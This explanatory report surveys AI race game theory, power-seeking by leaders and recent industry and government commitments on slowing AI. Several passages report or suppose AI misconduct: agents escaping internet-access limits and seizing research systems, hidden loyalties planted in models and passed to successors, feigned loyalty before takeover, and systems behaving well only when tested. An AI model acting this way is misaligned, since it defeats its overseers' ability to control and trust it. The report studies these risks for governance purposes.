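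The cancellation also requires that a second project add no danger. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. Suppose the second project adds a fraction *k* of the first one's damage. Joining a rival who has already started then brings a benefit of 1 and adds damage of *k* × *r*, so it is worthwhile only if *k* × *r* is below 1. At *r* = 10, joining is a mistake if the second project adds more than a tenth as much damage as the first. Two projects with independent 10% chances of causing the same catastrophe would have a combined chance of 19%. The second would add 9 percentage points to the first one's 10, so *k* would be 0.9. To justify joining, someone who believes the danger is very large therefore needs a strong reason to think their own project would add little to it.

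### When losing to a rival also hurts

In Conitzer's game, a rival's success is neither good nor bad in itself, but many governments would see it as a disaster in its own right. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in a game between two states trying to build superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe, which lowers its chance of winning.

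A safe win is worth 1. A catastrophe costs *C*, and both states suffer it. Take two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires, and assume that the loser gets nothing. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues provide then give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
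| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

If the loser instead kept 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Leaving the loser better off would therefore help, as would making the danger better known.

If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. The leader will probably win even if it pauses, but the state behind may see cutting corners as its only chance and so may not follow the leader's example.

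The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see the danger as severe. They cite open letters by experts, opinion polls and new government institutes. But the polls are American, and in the game both governments have to believe in the danger.

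### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins the race. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

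Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The lost safety matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* equal teams, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Each additional team lowers *s*, because a team that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to cause the disaster itself, so it has less reason to be careful.

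The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the best team can keep a safety level of only its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity would double its safety to 0.6.

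There are exceptions. If teams know only their own ability, and ability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win. If enmity is low and ability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

The figures in the table are also pessimistic because, at an enmity of 1, the teams consider a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. People who expect a catastrophe to kill them are unlikely to see the two as equally bad.

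### Rivals who can respond to each other

Armstrong's teams each make one choice and cannot react to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

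The result depends on how the yearly risk compares with the profit from racing. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, there are two thresholds:

Lower threshold: (1 − 0.5) × (20% − 10%) = 5% a year

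Upper threshold: (1 − 0.5) × 20% = 10% a year

If the risk is below 5%, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. Between 5% and 10%, they may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10%, holding back remains stable but constant racing does not. So two selfish firms could restrain each other without a government, partly because each knows that speeding up would restart the race. But this fails if safety research is already a long way behind, because the leader then does better to keep racing than to wait for it.

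Secrecy makes matters worse. A firm that can hide its models until release can build a lead before its rival responds, so in the middle range restraint survives only if the rival can respond quickly. This is a practical problem because outsiders cannot see companies' unreleased models, such as Anthropic's.

The two models differ on the effects of information because rivals can use it in different ways. In Armstrong's model, teams can respond to a strong rival only by taking more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm can slow down when it sees the other do so, and speed up if the other cheats. Publishing details of how far along each company is could therefore do harm where there is no agreement, but might help to keep an existing agreement going.

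### The security dilemma

States have faced this kind of problem for much longer than AI companies have. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain once needed a large navy to protect its trade, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Advanced AI has a similar double use, since a system that finds security flaws for its owner to repair can also find them in a rival's computers.

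According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state can wait to see what the other side does only if it could survive being cheated. Similarly, a starving hunter may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. When the United States debated whether to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

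People who expect superintelligence to give its owner permanent control over everyone else have the same fear. The forum post *Towards mutually assured cooperation* adds that rivals may recognize the decisive moment only in hindsight, which pushes them to act early.

Fear can also make people overlook restraint as an option. Jervis describes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. If both built, according to the memo, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memo left out the possibility that neither would build.

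Leaders who don't understand the dilemma can make it worse by treating a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no country had reason to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning an attack. Jervis argues that British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s by treating Hitler as though he had limited and legitimate grievances, and that their policy helped destroy Europe.

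### Why the people under threat stay divided

Even people who have no wish to race may fail to organize against those who do. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a movement of people who stand to lose their livelihoods, and later their influence, to AI. Its members can unite, which improves their chance of winning, but each must pay a cost now, and any one of them can block the move. A member agrees only if:

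Increase in the chance of winning × value of winning > cost of uniting

If uniting raises the chance of winning from 20% to 50%, winning has to be worth more than about 3.3 times what a member gives up by joining. A defeatist who expects the chance to rise only from 1% to 2% will join only if winning is worth over 100 times what they give up. The same threshold applies to a complacent member who expects the chance to rise from 98% to 99%. People who think the cause is hopeless and people who think it is safe may therefore both decline to join.

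The other weaknesses affect the value of winning. Some members care too little about the future or underestimate the harm. Others expect to benefit from the other side's victory, so they would refuse to unite even if doing so required no sacrifice. This is a serious obstacle with AI because many companies and investors expect to profit from it.

Park and Tegmark illustrate the model with digital artists. In 2022 some artists were alarmed by AI image generators, but others believed the threat was exaggerated and waited. Within a year the generators had improved enough to take away many artists' income. Hollywood writers acted earlier, and a strike of 146 days won them significant protection against AI. These examples make the argument plausible but don't test it, because Park and Tegmark chose cases that fit it. They also assume a strong opponent, against which unity always helps.

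### Missing players, beliefs and payments

Most of these models have only two players. In the flammable house, each additional neighbour is another person who might light a candle. With *r* at 10 and one neighbour, abstaining is the better choice as long as the chance that the neighbour lights a candle is below 90%. With four neighbours who decide independently, each one's chance must be below about 44%. If *r* is 3/2 and there are still four neighbours, each one's chance must be below about 10%.

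The players also tend to agree about the danger, whereas real developers don't. Suppose that one player puts *r* at 10 and the other at ½. The optimist will start whatever the other does. If a second project adds no danger, the pessimist then does best to start too, so one confident developer is enough to set off a race.

A payment could sometimes prevent this. The optimist expects to gain ½ from going ahead, while the pessimist expects to lose 9 even after joining in. If the pessimist paid the optimist an amount between ½ and 9 and both abstained, both would be better off. The Montreal Protocol's fund similarly helped poorer countries to give up CFCs. But paying a rival may make it stronger, and other developers might threaten to start just to get paid.

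States and companies are not single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that the US holds a presidential election every four years, so its leaders may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest. The models also don't account for people wanting power for its own sake.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Many developers accept that the danger is real but still think it right to continue, arguing that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. In a 2023 interview quoted by Park and Tegmark, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such concerns would be left to build it.

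Others worry about handing power to a rival state. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which said in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

A careful developer that joins the race can lower the risk of catastrophe, but it can also raise it. Suppose a careful developer's project has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 15% chance. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 15%. If it joins, has an even chance of finishing first, and the race ends there, the average risk falls to 10%. But if competition makes both developers less careful and raises each project's risk by more than five percentage points, joining has made everyone less safe. The race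 may also continue after the first project succeeds. If both projects finish and their risks are independent, the total risk is about 19%, even if neither developer becomes less careful.

Every developer can believe that it is the careful one. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, even a well-intentioned leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead when a rival is close behind. A large lead would ease this pressure, but trying to gain one may alarm the other developers.

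Whether someone else will build self-improving AI anyway depends partly on what the first developer does, since a rival may be racing only because it expects everyone else to race. The claim that someone else will build it is more convincing if a rival doubts the danger or would go ahead even if others stopped.

Both arguments are much stronger against stopping alone than against stopping together. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies supported him. This is consistent with what he said in 2023, since a developer can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to slow down.

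## How do drives for power and control obstruct a united response?

Most models of an AI race leave out the possibility that leaders want to be in charge. Such a leader could reject an agreement that would leave everyone safe and prosperous. Scholars have long disagreed about why people and states struggle for power. Some blame human desire, while others blame the lack of an authority above states to protect them from each other. The remedy depends on the cause, because people can restrain leaders who are driven by ambition, but leaders who are driven by fear need a reason to feel safe from other states.

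### Desire or insecurity

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He explained that people can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they acquire more, so even those who aren't greedy seek power. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to make everyone keep the peace, but states have no such sovereign above them.

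In 1946 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau argued that most selfish wants have a natural limit, as when a hungry person stops eating once full. But he thought the desire to dominate would end only when there was nobody left to dominate.

Kenneth Waltz objected that human nature can't explain why war broke out in 1914 and not in 1910, because it was the same in both years. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states have to protect themselves because nobody else will, so even leaders who want only safety end up competing. John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that a state can't know how much power it will need in future, so its safest course is to become stronger than all its rivals. Waltz thought a state that tried this would usually drive the others to unite against it.

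If desire for power is the cause, people need ways to restrain whoever is in charge, such as elections, courts, and company boards that can dismiss a chief executive. If insecurity is the cause, inspections and penalties for cheating would do more than replacing a leader, since the next one faces the same rivals. If both are causes, neither remedy is enough by itself, because inspections will not satisfy a leader who wants to dominate, and one who doesn't may still race rivals out of fear. Applying Hobbes's own solution, a single sovereign, to the whole world would create an authority that might abuse its power.

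Both causes probably matter. Soviet leaders refused intrusive inspections for decades, and then Gorbachev accepted them while facing the same American rival, which suggests that the person in charge makes a difference. But the Soviet economy was in trouble by then, so his incentives had changed too.

### The need for power

Waltz's objection is weaker if leaders differ in how much they want power. The psychologist David Winter compared leaders he could not interview by scoring their speeches for mentions of controlling, influencing or impressing people. In 1987 he published scores for the first inaugural addresses of American presidents up to Ronald Reagan. Presidents with higher scores were more likely to take the country into war. The correlation was about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

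A correlation of 0.5 is large for psychology, but this one rests on only about 30 presidents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The cause is also unclear, because a president who takes office in a dangerous time has more reason to talk about power. Winter later reported a similar pattern in nearly four centuries of British royal speeches, and in government messages from 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis. The material in these later studies was new, but the researcher and the method were the same.

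People can also seek rank without trying to dominate. Joey Cheng and colleagues (2013) had nearly 200 students work in small groups on a survival problem and then rate one another. Some students gained influence by intimidating others (dominance) and some by showing knowledge that others respected (prestige). Both strategies worked, even when influence was measured by how closely the group's final answer matched each member's earlier private answer. The dominant students were less well liked. Later studies that followed student teams for months confirmed that prestige brings influence, but their results differ on whether dominance keeps working.

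The superpowers helped eradicate smallpox partly to show off their strengths. Ambitious leaders might similarly support an agreement on AI to get credit for making the technology safe, but credit would not satisfy someone who wants other people's obedience.

### Do powerful people overrate their control?

A leader with little desire for power might still take a terrible risk because they overestimate their control over the result. Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2009) tested whether power makes people overestimate their control. They asked some participants to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others to recall a time when someone had power over them. A comparison group recalled neither. Participants could then win money by predicting the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter roll it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll,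 compared with 69% of the comparison group and 58% of the low-power group.

The die experiment had 38 participants, so the gap between the high-power and comparison groups was about four people. Other experiments in the same paper used different measures and found similar results, but the die experiment appears to have no large published replication. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* reports an attempt to reproduce work by Fast and colleagues with online workers. Recalling a powerful moment did not improve the workers' mood as expected. A different exercise, which they disliked less, made them feel more powerful and did reproduce the original findings. Because the study dealt with mood and the feeling of power, it provides little evidence about whether the die result would replicate.

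Research on power has design problems. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64.4% compared high-power participants only with low-power participants. Without a neutral group, nobody can tell whether having power or lacking it caused the difference. Even so, researchers credited high power in more than half of these studies. Fast's die experiment at least had a neutral group. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, also warn that participants may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly.

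Other research casts doubt on how easily people imagine that they control chance. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020) concluded from 17 experiments with 10,825 participants that picking their own lottery ticket does not make people feel more likely to win. They had expected to confirm the opposite, which psychologists had believed since the 1970s. In one experiment, people who picked their own numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people who received random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. When choosers did seem more confident, it was because some of them already believed certain options were luckier.

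Klusowski and colleagues did not test power, so their results don't refute Fast's. But they are a reason not to read much into who wants to roll a die, since some people may simply enjoy it. Power could plausibly make leaders overrate their control, but studies of students recalling a powerful moment are weak evidence about presidents and chief executives.

### How small societies stop would-be rulers

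Many small societies have had no rulers, which is surprising if the desire for power is common. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed reports on 48 of them in 1993 and argued that their members did have ambitions but acted together against anyone who tried to dominate. They first criticized and ridiculed a would-be ruler, and if that failed, they ignored his orders or moved away. In extreme cases they drove him out or killed him. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, people belittled a successful hunter's meat so that he would not start to think of himself as a chief.

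Boehm worked from other people's field reports, which vary in quality, and some hunting and fishing societies did have chiefs and even slaves. His evidence shows that ambitious people can live as equals, but not that they do so naturally. Equality takes constant effort and depends on circumstances. A would-be ruler needed other people's help, others could see what he was doing, and no weapon made one man stronger than all the rest.

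### Who would control OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders faced a similar problem in 2017. OpenAI was a nonprofit, and they had realized that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most kinds of work, would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. They agreed to set up a for-profit company, then argued about who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published emails about this argument while Elon Musk, one of the founders, was suing it, so one side of the dispute chose what the public would see.

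Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four members and the other three founders would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. The board might grow to 16, and his four seats would then give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. But he also proposed that a new member could join only if all but one of the existing members agreed. Any two members could have blocked a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have kept his majority for as long as he liked.

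On 20 September, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Sam Altman that this structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but he had also said that he needed to be chief executive, despite hating the job, so that everyone would know who was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would keep control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended at the time. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control.

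Musk answered nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding the company unless the others firmly committed to staying. He left in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. But in a court filing quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk's side claims that his co-founders secretly had other plans, and cites Brockman's private diary.

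The emails fit both explanations of the struggle for power. Sutskever and Brockman suspected that control mattered to Musk for its own sake. But anyone who expects somebody else to rule through AI also has a defensive reason to want control, and Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. His co-founders shared this fear. In July Musk had also forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, commenting that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work.

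Musk recognized the danger of competition but still did not give way over ownership of a new company. On 4 September 2017, he warned on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The same day, Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the company.

The founders succeeded in one sense, because nobody got the control that Sutskever and Brockman feared. But while a forager band was rid of a bully once he left, Musk eventually started another frontier developer after his departure. The founders also found it easier to state the common interest than to act on it. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," but the same email proposed increasing the staff to 900 by the end of 2020.

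### Leaders who expect the winner to rule

Heads of state have made similar predictions about AI. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. In his introduction to the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, Donald Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

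Such statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. A speech to students may be meant to inspire them, and a government plan has to win support for spending. But rivals have to plan for the possibility that leaders mean what they say, so a leader who describes AI as the way to rule the world makes it harder for everyone else to treat uncontrolled AI as the main danger.

### AI-enabled coups

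AI could also help someone seize power in their own country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup against Gorbachev collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Advanced AI could do the work of all these people. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could concentrate power in a small group. Each would remove one of the conditions that allowed small societies to stop a would-be ruler.

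| Mechanism | How it would work | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | AI replaces soldiers and officials, and obeys one person | People can refuse to help |
| Secret loyalty | AI appears to serve an institution but works for someone else | People can see what is happening |
| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design | Opponents have comparable strength |

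Open loyalty could arise without a plot. Suppose an army rushes to deploy robots because a rival is doing the same. Its engineers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order from the head of state. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a coup would not require every unit to be automated.

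Secret loyalty would more likely start inside an AI company. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, much as the coding agents in earlier experiments passed on an unsafe instruction. Years later, an army might buy systems descended from these models, and even a careful inspection might find nothing, especially if the company's AI was much better than the inspectors'.

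Exclusive access to advanced AI would be dangerous even if armies never used autonomous weapons. Forethought estimates that a leading company might be able to run millions or billions of human-level AI workers by 2030. A small group with sole access to them could plan a political campaign against the constitution, or build weapons without employing anyone who might warn the public.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than any available when the report came out. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought calls the deception basic and easy to discover. The report's proposed safeguards include audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

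These safeguards can conflict with protection against uncontrolled AI. Someone worried about theft or a runaway system may want a single, heavily guarded project that few people can enter. Forethought recommends against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because it would give a few people exclusive access. If two countries ran a joint project, each would also have to worry that the other's officials might secretly gain control of it. So even people who fully agree about the danger from AI may refuse to put anyone in charge of preventing it.

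### Would rulers refuse to share power with AI?

The desire for control could also bring leaders together, as Geoffrey Hinton argued at a Swedish engineering academy. *Geoffrey Hinton*, an AiNews.com article by Alicia Shapiro written with help from ChatGPT, quotes him as saying that countries will not cooperate on autonomous weapons but will cooperate to stop AI from taking over, because "all of the countries don't want that to happen". He thinks China's leaders would want to keep human control of AI to preserve their own power. He compares such cooperation to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent a nuclear catastrophe.

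Rulers sometimes give up strength to stay in charge. Many dictators have divided their armed forces or dismissed able generals for fear of a coup, even though this made their armies worse at fighting. A ruler like this might well reject an AI system too capable to control.

But rulers have also armed servants whose loyalty they misjudged. Sultans in medieval Egypt bought boys as slaves and trained them as soldiers, called Mamluks. The Mamluks had no families nearby and were supposed to be loyal only to their master. In 1250 they killed the new sultan and took the power that the sultans had expected to keep for themselves.

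Hinton's argument fails for the same reason if each leader expects to control the AI. Let *c* be a leader's estimate of the chance of gaining unrivalled power through AI and keeping the AI obedient. Let *V* be how much the leader values that outcome, with their present position worth 1 and losing everything worth 0. If they expect to keep *w* by holding back, they will go ahead when:

*c* × *V* > *w*

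A leader who loves power has a high *V*, and one who overrates their control has a high *c*. Fear of a rival lowers *w*, since holding back may mean losing anyway. The table gives the lowest *c* at which a leader would go ahead, for some invented values.

| | Expects to keep everything by holding back (*w* = 1) | Expects to keep half (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Values unrivalled power slightly more than the present (*V* = 1.25) | 80% | 40% |
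| Values it three times as much (*V* = 3) | 33% | 17% |

Hinton's argument works best for the leader at the top left, who is comfortable and has little fear of rivals. An ambitious leader who fears a rival might accept a five-in-six chance of losing everything.

Rival leaders can't all be right to feel confident of winning. If three rivals each believe they have a 60% chance of gaining unrivalled power, their estimates add up to 180%. Only one can win, so their true chances can't average more than a third.

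A leader who used AI to seize power would be especially vulnerable to losing it to the AI. Forethought warns that if the AI only pretended to be loyal, a coup might succeed for a while before the AI took over. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone attempting this has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check. A leader who removed the people who could refuse orders would also remove those who could help against the AI.

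Whether AI has ambitions of its own may not matter. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article in Scientific American, says that AI may have no built-in desire to dominate, but that people do and could bring it to their partnership with machines. Hinton's argument covers only AI that takes power from rulers, so it does not address AI that takes power from everyone else on a ruler's behalf.

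### What would change a leader's expectations

General warnings are unlikely to persuade a leader who believes that only other people's systems will fail. A test of the leader's own system, watched by technicians the leader trusts, would be more likely to. The technicians could check, for example, whether the system shuts down when ordered to in the middle of an important task, or whether it obeys when nobody seems to be looking.

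Suppose a leader is certain of finishing first and 90% sure of being able to control the system. They also believe that a system they can't control would fail such a test 90% of the time, and one they can control only 30% of the time. Each failure then divides the odds in favour of control, which start at 9 to 1, by 3. The leader's confidence drops from 90% to 75% after one failure, 50% after two, 25% after three and 10% after four.

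With the thresholds in the table, the comfortable, unafraid leader would stop after one failure. The ambitious leader would stop after three, or after four if also afraid of a rival. In practice it would probably take more failures, because engineers would claim to have fixed the fault after each test. Subordinates may also hide bad results from a leader who punishes failure. The OpenAI agents that seized parts of the company's own research systems were real evidence of this kind, but other leaders could blame the reduced safeguards or OpenAI's carelessness.

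A good test result can also mislead, because a system might behave well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. Investigators could measure this danger by planting a hidden goal in a model and asking others to find it. When researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2025, three of four teams found the goal, and the team that failed had the least access to the model. If rival governments ran the same test on a much more capable model and all their best teams failed, each would have reason to doubt its own system as well as the other's.

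If alignment research gave developers a reliable way to make AI obey, leaders would be right to expect to control it. They would then have less reason to cooperate against an AI takeover and more reason to fight over who controls the AI.

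## What have companies and governments agreed on so far?

By early December 2026, no agreement obliged two or more AI developers to slow down, though companies and governments had made a series of promises since July. These promises can be judged by whom they bind, what they limit, who checks compliance, and what happens to violators. The INF Treaty of 1987 was strong on the first three but weaker on the fourth, because a country that suspected cheating could do little except complain or leave.

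### Promises by companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

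The letter isn't binding, but it may have made later promises easier. In a Stag Hunt, each hunter has to trust the others, so it helps to know that they also want the stag. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing. He thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and other industry leaders also said that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

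They did not agree on how much to slow down or when. The one firm promise was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with this access can examine training as it happens, well before a model's release. But they still depend on the company. For example, Anthropic could redact METR's report on its progress.

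OpenAI has also paused some of its own work. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would also stop training, testing or using its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. These were real sacrifices for a company in a race, but they came after its controls had failed, and OpenAI alone decides when such a pause ends.

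Anthropic's latest step was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, though no accident had preceded it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

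According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on capabilities. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

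Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, since a company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. But a single delay does little to the overall pace. Suppose that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old speed and that all progress stopped for the six weeks. Over a year, it would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old speed:

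2 × (52 − 6) = 92

Without the delay it would have made 104.

Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its safety work in January. The company could also abandon such restraint. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment. Shareholders may also have views on these measures, since Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement.

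### The White House accord

The main joint commitment by frontier developers since July is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Several of the same companies had already made voluntary safety commitments together at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

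Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
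4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The companies agreed on deadlines when they met government officials on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before a company has to meet any minimum standard.

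Including training in the accord is valuable because a self-improving system could become dangerous before its developer released it. However, the auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as designed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

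Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she may gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset it.

The accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models, how much compute it may use, or whether AI may build its own successor. It also contains no penalty for companies that break it, though investors or customers who felt misled might sue under other laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is accurate about speed, but "police yourselves" is a little harsh, because the accord does provide for outside auditors.

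### Statements and talks between governments

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president posted on his website. They want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release and to independent evaluation. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

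The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the statement appeared, according to The Jakarta Post, though it remains open to others. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because nearly all frontier developers are based there. Most signatories have little direct power over those companies. The European Union has more, because it can set conditions for selling AI in Europe.

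After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the United States and China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

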